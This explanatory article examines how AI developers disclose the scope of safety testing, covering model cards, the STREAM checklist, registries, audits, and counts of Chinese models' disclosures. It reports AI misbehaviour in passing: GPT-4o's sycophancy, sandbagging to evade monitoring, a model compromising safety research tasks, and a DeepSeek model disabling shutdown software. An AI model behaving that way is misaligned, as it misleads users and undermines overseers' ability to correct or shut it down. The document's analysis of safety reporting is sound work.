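# Public Disclosure of What AI Safety Testing Covered: Standards, Registries and Their Absence

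## What it means to disclose the scope of a safety test

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous behaviour before release. They check, for example, whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, or whether it gives harmful advice to a person in distress. Developers usually publish some account of this testing, but no common rule sets what it must contain, and no public register collects these accounts. Disclosing the scope of a test means stating which system the testers ran, which risks they looked for and how hard they looked, who they were, and what they left out.

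### A missing test in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, four days after starting to release it. The update had made the model sycophantic, so it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of accuracy. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

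On May 2, OpenAI published a longer post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describing the review that the update had passed. Staff ran automated tests of personality and of skills such as mathematics and coding, and experts talked to the model. Safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and a small group of ordinary users tried the new version. The scores looked good and the trial users liked the model. Some of the experts said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it. The company conceded that it "didn't have specific deployment evaluations tracking sycophancy", although staff had discussed the risk for a while and its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* treats this as an admission that OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before the rollout. That is a fair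 description of the formal tests, though the experts' unease suggests that informal testing had picked up something.

Nobody outside the company could have known any of this on the day of release. OpenAI described its safety testing publicly for "big new launches", and it had not proactively announced this update because it expected the change to be subtle. If the model's sycophancy had been less obvious, the public might never have learned that the release process had no test for it. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to that process and to explain known limitations when it announced smaller updates too.

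### Model reports and the tests in them

The usual place for such information is a model report, also called a system card or model card, which a developer publishes about a model and its safety tests. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term "model card" and proposed that every released model carry a record of one or two pages, much as electronic components come with datasheets. Its template covers the model's version, its intended and out-of-scope uses, the test data, the results for different groups of people, and a closing list of caveats that should name any relevant group missing from the test data. One worked example shows why the template includes the version. Version 1 of a classifier that flags toxic comments performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did much better.

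Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a model card's value depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. They thought it unlikely that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones, and they recommended outside audits as a complement.

Reports have since grown a great deal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with a dated change log, in which the company records, among other things, that it corrected a set of health scores after finding a misconfigured test. Three kinds of safety test supply most of the evidence in reports of this sort:

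- A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which makes results comparable across models.
- In red-teaming, testers play the attacker and try to provoke harmful behaviour, often changing tactics as they go.
- A human uplift study measures how much a model helps people, typically by comparing a group that has the model with a group that has only ordinary tools such as internet search.

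Readers need different facts about a benchmark than about an uplift study. The number of questions matters for a benchmark, while an uplift study is hard to interpret without a description of its participants. For this reason, the first version of *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting checklist proposed by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), covers only benchmarks.

### The parts of scope

Eight facts together fix what a test covered.

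| Part of scope | What a reader needs to know | How leaving it out misleads |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Which model the testers ran, and whether users received the same one | A good score for one version passes as a score for another |
| Safeguards | Whether refusal training and filters were on or off | A dangerous model behind a filter looks like a harmless model |
| Risks covered | Which harms the testers had in mind, and who might cause them | "Passed safety testing" seems to include harms that nobody looked for |
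| Methods | The kind of test, the number of tasks, the scoring and the comparison score | The same number can be alarming or reassuring |
| Elicitation | The prompts, tools, attempts and extra training that testers used to bring out the model's full ability | Weak effort looks like weak ability |
| Time allowed | How long the testers had, and how long anyone had to weigh the results before release | A hurried test that found nothing looks like a thorough one |
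| Tester | Who ran the test, and their ties to the developer | A company's verdict on itself passes as independent |
| Exclusions | Which tests or tasks the testers dropped, and why | Readers assume that the dropped part would have gone like the rest |

A model's name may not identify the version that was tested. In August 2026 OpenAI put a new model called GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT, while its coding product kept using an older model with the same name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for that update, distinguishes the two by month. Its cybersecurity results come from near-final checkpoints, which are saved states of a model in training, and OpenAI adds that it did no new training aimed at cyber skills between those checkpoints and the launch. If the card didn't mention the checkpoints, a reader would assume the scores came from the released models.

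The same card shows why readers need a comparison score to interpret a result. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 44% on questions about faulty laboratory protocols, below OpenAI's threshold of 54%, which is the level of a PhD scientist at the 80th percentile. On a separate set of virology questions, the corresponding threshold is 31%, so a score of 44% would have passed.

Safeguards can lower a score without lowering the underlying ability. McCaslin and colleagues warn that testing a model only with safeguards on makes it look less dangerous than it would be once someone found a way around them. Refusals raise a similar problem, since naive scoring counts them as wrong answers. OpenAI therefore also reported scores on one test of hands-on biological knowledge with every refusal counted as a success. By that measure, both August models passed the expert threshold of 80%.

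A "safe" result is most fragile at elicitation, the attempt to bring out everything a model can do. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out the reasoning behind such a result. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design a stand-in task for each, try to get the model to perform it, and treat failure as a sign of safety. The inference holds only if the list of harms is complete, if anyone able to do the real harm could also do the stand-in task, and if the testers brought out everything the model can do. If they missed a relevant capability, the test gives a false negative. A model may also underperform on purpose. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do so undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

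Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish and justify these assumptions for outside experts to review, and to halt development where the justification fails. They also hold that many of the assumptions cannot be well justified at present, so the demand to halt would stop a good deal of current work. Developers could still publish and justify their assumptions without accepting that demand, and even careful reports could benefit. For example, OpenAI says in one part of the August card that testing at maximum reasoning effort gives "an upper bound" on capabilities, and in another that its evaluations represent "a lower bound". Only the lower bound is defensible, because better prompts or further training could always bring out more.

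The length of a test can change its result. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, measured sycophancy by having one language model play a stubborn, mistaken user who argued with the model under test for up to 25 turns. They counted a collapse when the tested model asserted the user's false premise as its own view. On 100 questions built on stereotypes, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra collapsed in none of the conversations within five turns and in 20% within 25, so a developer who ran only the five-turn version could have truthfully reported a collapse rate of zero. On 100 questions with a false factual premise, its rate rose from 25% to 65%, and that of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 51% to 97%. Another language model judged the conversations, and a human annotator who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 88% of them. The exact percentages are therefore somewhat uncertain, but the rate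 rose with more turns for every model.

The setting in which a model is tested can also affect the results. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found more sycophancy when agent software had a model reconsider and refine its answers over several rounds than when the model answered once. A report on tests of the model alone would miss this, even if it named the version correctly.

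### Three kinds of silence

A model report may give readers no usable answer about a risk for three reasons. The risk may be untested, as sycophancy was in the formal evaluations of April 2025. A test may be unreported because the developer withheld its result. Or a result may be unexplained because the report gives a score without the details needed to interpret it.

When a safety report doesn't mention a risk, readers can't tell whether nobody tested for it or someone tested and didn't report the result. A result published without details of the test may be no more informative than a missing one, even though it looks like an answer, because the test could have been too short or too weak to find anything. Depending on what is missing, someone should run the test, release the result or supply the details, but outsiders who can't tell what is missing don't know which to ask for.

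In the August 2026 card, OpenAI explains some gaps in its testing but leaves another unclear. It says it skipped a test on packaging viral shells because two related tests had already come out below the danger threshold, so the third could not change the overall verdict. It says it also skipped tests of whether the models could speed up AI research because GPT-5.6 Sol performed much like its July predecessor. It ran 34 of the 40 challenges in a hacking benchmark because of technical trouble with the rest. Readers can dispute these reasons because OpenAI disclosed them. However, the text gives no result for sycophancy, fifteen months after OpenAI promised to make sycophancy tests part of its release process. The card does include a score for emotional reliance, a related problem. Readers cannot tell whether OpenAI tested these models for sycophancy and omitted the result or did not run the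 test.

A company that discloses little isn't necessarily hiding something. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) interviewed developers about why they publish so little on matters such as environmental impact and the labour behind training data. They found that developers give such disclosures low priority unless the disclosures help sell the product or satisfy a legal requirement.

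### How selective reporting misleads

Unreported tests do more damage than their number suggests, and a hypothetical with invented figures shows why. Suppose that a model really is dangerous in some respect, and that its developer has ten versions of a test for the danger, with different questions, prompts or graders. Each version has a 20% chance of wrongly showing the model as safe, and the errors are independent. A single version gets the answer right with probability 0.8, so all ten get it right with probability 0.8^10, or about 0.107. The chance that at least one wrongly shows the model as safe is therefore

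1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.893,

or about 89%. A developer who wants a reassuring result will nearly always have one to publish. A reader who sees only that result, and knows that the test errs one time in five, will put the risk of a false all-clear at 20%. With all ten results on the table, the same reader would typically see about two passes and eight warnings. The independence assumption does much of the work here. Versions that share questions or prompts tend to fail together, and if all ten always failed together the figure would drop back to 20%.

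Something similar has happened with tests of general quality. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that it let a few companies test many variants in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. The version on the leaderboard was also not guaranteed to be the one that customers could use. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard. Chatbot Arena measures popularity rather than danger, and McCaslin and colleagues treat the testing of many variants as a practice that might spread to safety testing.

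Selective reporting can also happen without intent to deceive. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a team that runs three trials and publishes only the one with a positive result. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), developers may face pressure to report defences that held up, while attacks that nobody ran and results that are awkward to disclose are left out. The survey recommends registering test protocols in advance and keeping null results, as medical researchers try to do with clinical trials.

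### Standards, registries, audits and incident databases

Proposals to improve matters draw on four instruments, which people easily confuse because all of them go by the name of transparency.

A disclosure standard is a fixed list of facts that every published account of a test must include. It addresses unexplained results. It can also reveal which risks were not tested, if the list names the risks and requires an entry for each, even if the entry is "not tested". It does little about unreported tests, since a developer can fill in every field for the tests it publishes and never mention the others.

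A registry is a single searchable public record, kept by someone other than the tester, with one entry per model, test or study. If developers add entries only after publishing, readers can more easily spot missing information across many models, but they can't tell why it is missing. Under prospective registration, the tester records a test and its planned measures before running it, so anyone can see if a result never appears. In the hypothetical above, readers would see ten registered versions and only one published score. This works only if testers have to register, or lose something by not registering.

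In an audit, an outside body examines the developer's tests and records, including material the public does not see. An auditor with enough access can find unreported tests and check whether the published account is true, which neither a standard nor a registry does by itself. The public benefits only to the extent that the auditor is allowed to report what it finds. Where details would help an attacker, the auditor can publish an attestation, a statement that it has seen the withheld material. Readers then have to trust the auditor's judgment on the unexplained result.

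An incident database collects reports of harm or malfunction from systems already in use. It does not require the tester's cooperation, and it can point to an untested risk, but only after users have encountered it. Users' complaints about GPT-4o could have been entered in such a database within days of the release. They would not have shown whether OpenAI had missed the problem or had measured it and launched anyway. Outsiders learned that only because the company chose to explain.

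## Three developers' reports checked against the STREAM checklist

STREAM, short for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports", is a standard for disclosing tests for chemical and biological weapons risk. Two months after its publication in August 2025, three of its authors used it to grade model reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The grades show what readers could learn about these tests from the better-documented reports of that period.

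### Who wrote the checklist and what it covers

Eight people wrote STREAM, including staff of METR, an independent tester of AI models, and SecureBio, a biosecurity group that designs its own tests. Others work at the policy institute GovAI and at Stanford University. STREAM builds on an older checklist that one of the eight, Luca Righetti, wrote for reports on weapons-related tests. The three lead authors each extended that checklist separately, merged their drafts, and then collected comments from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies. Five people also tried a late draft on two model reports to see whether different readers would give the same grades.

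STREAM adapts or drops criteria that people consulted on it, some of them familiar with testing inside the companies, flagged as too sensitive to publish. These changes probably made the checklist easier to adopt, and may also have made it less demanding.

Version 1 applies only to benchmarks of chemical and biological ability. McCaslin and colleagues chose this area because security and law enforcement bodies have long studied chemical and biological misuse, and because experts seem to agree more about danger thresholds there than in many other areas. They think the checklist would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity or to AI systems that improve themselves.

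The restriction to benchmarks is a bigger limitation. Epoch AI, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, put benchmarks at around 40% of Anthropic's tests of biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch counted only closed questions with automatic grading. STREAM also covers open-ended ones, so it leaves out somewhat less than these figures imply, but still a good deal. For Claude Opus 4, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists a trial of how much the model helped people with acquiring bioweapons, as well as red-teaming by outside experts. McCaslin and colleagues think uplift studies can come closer to the real risk than benchmarks do, but they offer only preliminary advice on how to report such studies.

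Graders also count only what appears in a single document. A developer gets no credit for human scores published in a benchmark's own paper unless the developer repeats them in its model report. The rule is strict, but it means readers don't have to assemble the evidence themselves.

### The 28 criteria

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. Each criterion has a minimum requirement, and most also list further details that earn full credit. The table shows one criterion from each group.

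| Group | Criteria in group | Minimum for one criterion | Full credit adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which ability the test measures, who might misuse it and how | Why the test is a suitable measure, and its main limitations |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many questions the model answered | If these were a selection, the size of the full test and how the testers chose |
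| Model elicitation | 3 | A list of the methods used to bring out the model's ability | Prompt design, limits on time and text length, other settings |
| Model performance | 3 | A margin of error for the score | The number of times the testers ran the test |
| Baseline performance | 5 | The number of human participants and their qualifications | How the testers recruited them |
| Results interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion | Whether the developer put this on record before testing |

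A biology score is relevant to weapons risk only if the questions resemble something an attacker would have to do. Under STREAM's threat relevance criteria, a developer must therefore describe the attacker, the route to misuse and the AI ability that would help, print at least one sample question with an answer, and explain how strongly a given score counts as evidence. In STREAM's model answer, a fictional developer states in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would rule out expert skill at fixing failed experiments. A score above 60% would be only weak evidence of danger, because the multiple-choice test is much easier than real laboratory work.

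More STREAM criteria cover how a test is built and graded than any other topic. Small tests give noisy scores, answer keys contain errors, and multiple-choice options can reveal the answer. When answers are open-ended, human graders disagree, and language models used as graders have been biased towards answers from their own model family. A developer should state who or what graded the answers and how well the graders agreed.

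The checklist's elicitation section requires developers to identify the model version, the safeguards in force and the methods used to get the model's best performance. Safeguards can hide an ability, but removing them doesn't always raise the score. In two chemical and biological tests in OpenAI's o1 report, the version with safeguards did better than the version without, possibly because the extra training that removes refusals also damages performance. McCaslin and colleagues say developers should ideally test both versions.

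The performance criteria call for suitable summary figures, usually the average and the best score. The best score matters in this field because a single dangerous answer could be enough to do harm. Developers must also give results under other test conditions or state that they tried none, which makes it harder to publish only the results from the most convenient set-up.

The baseline criteria cover the score against which a model is compared, preferably one from human experts. Developers who include a human baseline must describe the participants, the time and tools they had, and what motivated them. If the experts were bored or rushed, their low scores would make the model look more dangerous than it is. Developers without a human baseline must explain why and offer another comparison. STREAM warns that comparing a model only with other models can cause "ratcheting", in which each new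 model looks like a small step up from the last while the absolute level of capability becomes alarming.

The criteria on interpretation cover the conclusion a developer draws from its scores, the evidence that would have overturned it, a forecast of how much better the model may perform within months, and any disagreement among staff. They also cover how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, since in some past releases it had only hours or days.

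### Grades and withheld details

A report earns one point on a criterion if it contains the whole minimum and all or most of the further details. The minimum alone earns half a point. A report missing any part of the minimum earns zero, whatever else it includes. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it satisfies every criterion. They added the half point to recognise honest but incomplete efforts.

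Some details could help an attacker, such as the methods testers used to get around safeguards. A developer can withhold such a detail without losing points if it confirms in the model report that it gave the information to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and that party provides an attestation. The rule doesn't specify how much the party must vouch for, and confirming receipt of a document is much weaker than confirming that the work in it was sound. For elicitation, at least, STREAM calls for an attestation that the work was rigorous.

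### The comparison of October 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The three reports came out between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, so none of the developers was trying to meet it. Reed and colleagues chose one report per company, and only from companies that had pledged to test for chemical and biological risk and had published enough to grade. The sample therefore leans towards the most open companies, since some others had released no report for their flagship models.

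For most tests, two of the three authors graded separately and wrote down their reasons. Because time was short, only one of them graded Gemini 2.5 Pro at first. All three then met to settle differences, mostly by consensus and in a few cases by majority vote. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising the grades. The paper doesn't report how often the two graders agreed, although STREAM asks developers to report this when people grade a test. Its authors concede that reasonable observers could grade some items differently.

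Reed and colleagues count 28 criteria in the standard but 23 in their results. They don't explain the difference, which most likely arises because some criteria exclude each other. Three apply only when people grade the answers and another three only when a model does. Three more apply if the developer used a human baseline, and two if it did not. One test can therefore face at most

3 + 6 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 5 = 23

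criteria, in the order of the groups in the table above. A multiple-choice test needs no grader's judgment, so without a human baseline it faces 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 5 = 19. That matches the figure Reed and colleagues give for the best-documented Gemini tests.

For each criterion, the check used the best grade that any test in any report had earned. By this generous measure, developers at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, eight of them fully. No report met the other seven, even partly. Individual tests scored well below this combined result.

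| Model report | Test | Criteria at least partly met | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Open-ended questions on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-documented test, on laboratory biology | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-documented tests, on virology and on weapons-related knowledge | 5 of 19 | 26% |

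These shares include partly met criteria, so the scores in points would be lower. The two o3 rows show that detail varied a good deal within a single report.

Developers could have supplied some of the missing information with very little effort. A public benchmark's own paper often gives the number of questions and the scores of human experts, which a developer need only copy. Each company could also have learned from the others. Only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for its virology results, but it left out the human scores that OpenAI and Anthropic included.

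Oversight is a less likely explanation for the seven criteria that no developer met, which include a sample question, a full account of elicitation, and a statement of what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may fear helping attackers, giving away commercially valuable methods, or letting test questions leak into the training data of later models. They point out that OpenAI published redacted sample questions in 2024, and that a single question reveals little of a test. Anthropic partly disclosed what evidence would have changed its conclusion. It published a threshold for most of its individual benchmarks, but did not explain how the results would combine into a higher risk rating.

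### Three gaps in the 2025 reports

The paper's clearest worked example concerns the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio designed. The model has to work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks the one correct answer from a list, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. A reader would conclude that skill at virology had not changed from one model to the next.

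SecureBio recommends a harder format, in which the model must identify every correct statement. When SecureBio tested both models that way, the newer model, o3, did better after all, scoring 44% to o1's 35%.

The answer format can greatly change the odds of guessing correctly. Suppose a question comes with five statements. If exactly one is correct, a blind guess succeeds 20% of the time. If one or more may be correct, there are 2^5 − 1 = 31 possible answers, and a blind guess succeeds about 3% of the time. Partial knowledge also helps less in the harder format, because a model that recognises one correct statement still fails if it misses another. This leaves more room for a better model to outscore a weaker one. Reed and colleagues suspect that both models had reached the ceiling of the easier version. A ceiling as low as 59% is plausible, since McCaslin and colleagues cite earlier work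 in which several biology benchmarks levelled off well below 100%, probably because of errors in the tests.

The example is a little harsh on OpenAI. SecureBio published its recommended method after the o3 report came out, and OpenAI had used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one, so the questions changed as well as the format. Still, OpenAI could have warned readers that an easier format might hide progress. In the same report, it clearly explained that it had converted another benchmark, ProtocolQA, from multiple-choice to open-ended questions.

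The Gemini 2.5 Pro report lacked a human baseline. Google DeepMind compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. Reed and colleagues added published scores of human experts to the same chart. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, which is much more worrying than a modest gain over the previous version. However, the virology comparison is unfair to the humans because the experts took a harder format of the test than Gemini did, as Reed and colleagues note beneath the chart. Anyone who fills a gap in a report with figures from elsewhere risks this kind of mismatch, which is a good reason for the developer to supply the baseline itself.

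For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported results on a private set of 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions". It said the questions covered biological weapons and particular steps in making them, but gave no sample, not even a redacted one. Readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a course of action, or whether a good answer was a broad summary or a precise technical instruction.

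The small number of questions is another reason for caution. If we treat the 33 questions as a random sample of those Anthropic might have asked, a score of 50% has a standard error of √(0.25/33), or about 8.7 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 33% to 67%. Readers need to know the number of questions and something about their content before they can give such a score much weight.

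### Model reports in late 2026

The companies have since replaced all three models several times, and Reed and colleagues had the impression even in 2025 that reporting was becoming more detailed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of AI companies, cites the STREAM checklist alongside Audit Cards, a format for recording the conditions under which evaluators worked. Government bodies have also begun to write their own guidance. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian government recommends that evaluators state what a test is meant to inform and document their metrics, data and procedures. This guidance is much less specific than STREAM, but it isn't limited to one kind of risk.

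Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, does well on STREAM's question about which model version was tested. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic states that it tested the final versions unless it notes otherwise, and that it marks which of the two it used in each case.

Anthropic is less clear about safeguards. In the summary, it says Mythos 5.1 has "more permissive safeguards" than Fable 5.1 in areas such as biology. In the introduction, it says Mythos 5.1 has "no safeguards", and it also mentions a separate "helpful-only" version without any. Anthropic may mean that it removed the outer filters for testing but left the model's trained tendency to refuse in place. Readers can't tell whether refusals could have lowered Mythos 5.1's scores.

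Anthropic also states its conclusion and what it did as a result, which meets the minimum for another STREAM criterion. It judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It kept the biological safeguards of the previous Fable model.

The question of what would have changed such a conclusion was still drawing complaint in November 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes results from an exercise in which teams used the model on difficult biological tasks. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without it, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. No team's report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed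 with Anthropic that the model remained below the higher danger threshold, but wanted to know what sort of number would have crossed it. Version 1 of STREAM would not grade the exercise, because it is not a benchmark. The criterion on what would have changed the conclusion would still apply, since it covers the developer's overall judgment.

Anthropic may have moved away from that criterion on purpose. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of its report on Claude Mythos Preview, the safety policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on thresholds that rule a danger in or out and more on an overall assessment. This is reasonable, since no single benchmark settles whether a model is dangerous. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may prefer a broad judgment. They ask that a developer publish in advance an indicative set of results that would signal a substantially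 higher risk, and they would let it revise its view later. That request seems modest, and it would answer Mowshowitz's complaint.

### Changes of method from one report to the next

Readers need to compare reports over time to tell whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one, but developers make this difficult by changing their methods. For example, Anthropic has changed how it runs SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the tasks and gave it a planning tool. For Claude 4, it ran all 500 tasks, removed the planning tool and turned off extended reasoning. For Claude Opus 4.6, it turned reasoning on and averaged 25 trials. OpenAI used 477 of the tasks. A higher score in a later report may reflect a better model or a different set-up, and probably some of both.

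STREAM requires developers to disclose where they departed from the method a benchmark's designer recommends, but not where they departed from the method in their own previous report. A company could therefore follow the checklist in two consecutive reports and still publish scores that shouldn't be compared.

OpenAI is quite open about this problem in its September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra. It warns that readers should generally not compare the new results on its main safety tests with scores from earlier reports, because policies, graders and datasets change. Its figures for older models may also come from later versions of those models than the ones it tested at launch. When OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests after publication, it added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix so that readers could connect the old series with the new. It also gives 95% confidence intervals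 for a set of attacks on the model's refusals and states that it ran those attacks with the outer safeguards off. These tests are outside STREAM's current scope, but they show that its questions can be applied to other risks without much trouble.

Reusing a test makes comparison easier, at least until models master it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, still included the virology test from the o3 example. Two days after publication, Anthropic added a credit to one of the organisations behind the test, information that STREAM requires. Anthropic has also reused a newer test, in which the model designs RNA sequences. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the evidence behind the Mythos 5.1 decision, traces this test to Anthropic's May 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.8. MCNAIR knew of no more recent automated test for the higher biological threshold.

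Developers have also begun splitting their evidence across several documents. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page directs readers to separate safety reports for full results and to model cards for a summary. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports alongside its system cards. Under STREAM's single-document rule, someone grading only the Google model card would mark it down for omitting information that the safety report may well include. A future version of the checklist could allow a fixed set of linked documents, though readers would have more to search.

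### What a full score would leave open

McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM grades the reporting of tests, not the testing itself. A developer could earn every point for a badly designed test if it described the design well enough for readers to see the flaws. They therefore advise against using the grades to judge whether a model is safe. A high score also doesn't mean that outsiders can repeat the work, because even tests reported in great detail may use private versions of a model or private questions.

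The Norwegian research institute Simula reviewed Anthropic's June 2026 report in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. It found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, which depended on internal software, large computing budgets or settings that the public can't use. Simula found similar practices in reports from OpenAI and Google, and rated Anthropic as more forthcoming than either about comparisons with other models.

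Its reviewers also objected to how Anthropic presented one result. British government testers had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic included this finding, but the reviewers thought it gave the finding too little emphasis, placing it beneath a reassuring headline. A report would get full marks on a checklist that only covers whether a fact is present, even if most readers overlook that fact.

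Like any disclosure standard, STREAM also does little about tests that a developer never mentions. Leaving out a test can raise the share of criteria that a report meets. The two o3 tests in the table above together met 19 of 42 applicable criteria, or 45%. If OpenAI had left out the long-form questions, the share would have been 55%, because the remaining test was better documented. Neither paper combines its grades this way, but a regulator or journalist who wanted a single number per company might.

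Two of the criteria encourage somewhat broader disclosure. Developers must state whether they tried other test conditions, and for full credit they must describe any important evidence beyond the benchmarks. In STREAM's model answer, the fictional developer discloses that it also examined 12 threat scenarios whose details it considers too dangerous to publish. A real developer that had examined the same 12 could leave that sentence out, and a grader who had only the report could not detect the omission.

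## Outside counts of which models have published safety tests

Reed and colleagues needed three people to grade three model reports for the STREAM comparison. Nobody has examined the thousands of other models that closely, but several groups have used public documents to build partial registers, which cover many more models in much less detail.

### Releases by nine Chinese developers

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, made the count that comes closest to a register of safety tests. Its researchers listed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and September 15, 2026, and looked for a published safety result for each. The Indian Express reports that they found a result for 31 releases, or 3.6%. Only nine releases, or 1.1%, had a result public by launch day. The researchers found no safety disclosure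 at all for 813.

These figures leave 13 releases (857 − 31 − 813) in neither group. Those 13 may have come with some safety information that the researchers couldn't match to a particular model, but the press accounts don't explain them.

According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), the list contained 741 models meant for products and 116 research models. The researchers searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports. They counted a disclosure only if it gave a number or a substantive conclusion about a named model, on subjects such as harmful output, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities or resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals). General claims about safe training or testing didn't count. DeepSeek, for example, says in a public document that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks on its models.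 That may well be true, but the statement doesn't give results for any particular model.

SemiAnalysis also did not apply a flagship model's result to its smaller or later versions. This is sensible, since a small version can behave differently from a large one, but it lowers the percentage. A developer that released a model in ten sizes and tested only the largest would score 10%, while a developer with a single tested model would score 100%. Companies name and divide their versions differently, and SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank companies on safety.

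The list begins in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the overall share probably reflects current practice less accurately than a count of the past year would.

The firm also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests of dangerous capabilities across cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This finding avoids most of the problems above, and it holds whether or not small variants and old research models are counted.

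SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for US developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some major launches, and California law now requires some publication. But if every variant and update counted as a release, American companies would have published safety results for well below 100% of their releases. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, for example, had no published safety result at launch.

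### What "nothing found" can mean

An empty entry is as ambiguous as a gap in a model report, since the developer may have tested the model privately. Colville, an analyst at the think tank ASPI, writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese labs withhold the details of their internal safety tests. Developers can also remove information they have published. Colville reports that Z.ai removed from its website a public ledger of software vulnerabilities that its model GLM-5.3 had identified. The company now says it will publish future findings through state databases.

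Outside groups may also have tested a model. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, ran 34 evaluations of a new DeepSeek model through the ordinary customer interface. The model disabled software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests that warned it of imminent shutdown, and in 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* calls the report an unusual public assessment of a Chinese model by a Chinese group. DeepSeek released this model after SemiAnalysis had closed its list, but a search of model cards, launch notes and technical reports would probably miss outside tests of earlier models too.

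CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, lists the developer's results separately from its own in its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, so readers can see both what the developer reported and what has been tested since. Under the heading for the developer's results, CAISI notes that Z.ai reported none on agent security. It then gives results from its own tests, in which attackers tried to hijack the model through emails, calendar events and documents.

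Searchers can also miss published information. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) looked for public information on 100 points about each of six companies, once by hand and once with an AI agent. On average, the agent found relevant material that the people had overlooked on 13 of the 100 points, and it missed material that the people had found on eight. The people also had to check everything the agent returned, because some of it only looked relevant. A second search might fill some of SemiAnalysis's 813 empty entries, but only a very large number of oversights would change the overall picture.

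### How Evaluation Cards organises published scores

SemiAnalysis started from a list of releases and looked for results. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) start from published results of all kinds and try to make them comparable. Their public database draws on three kinds of source.

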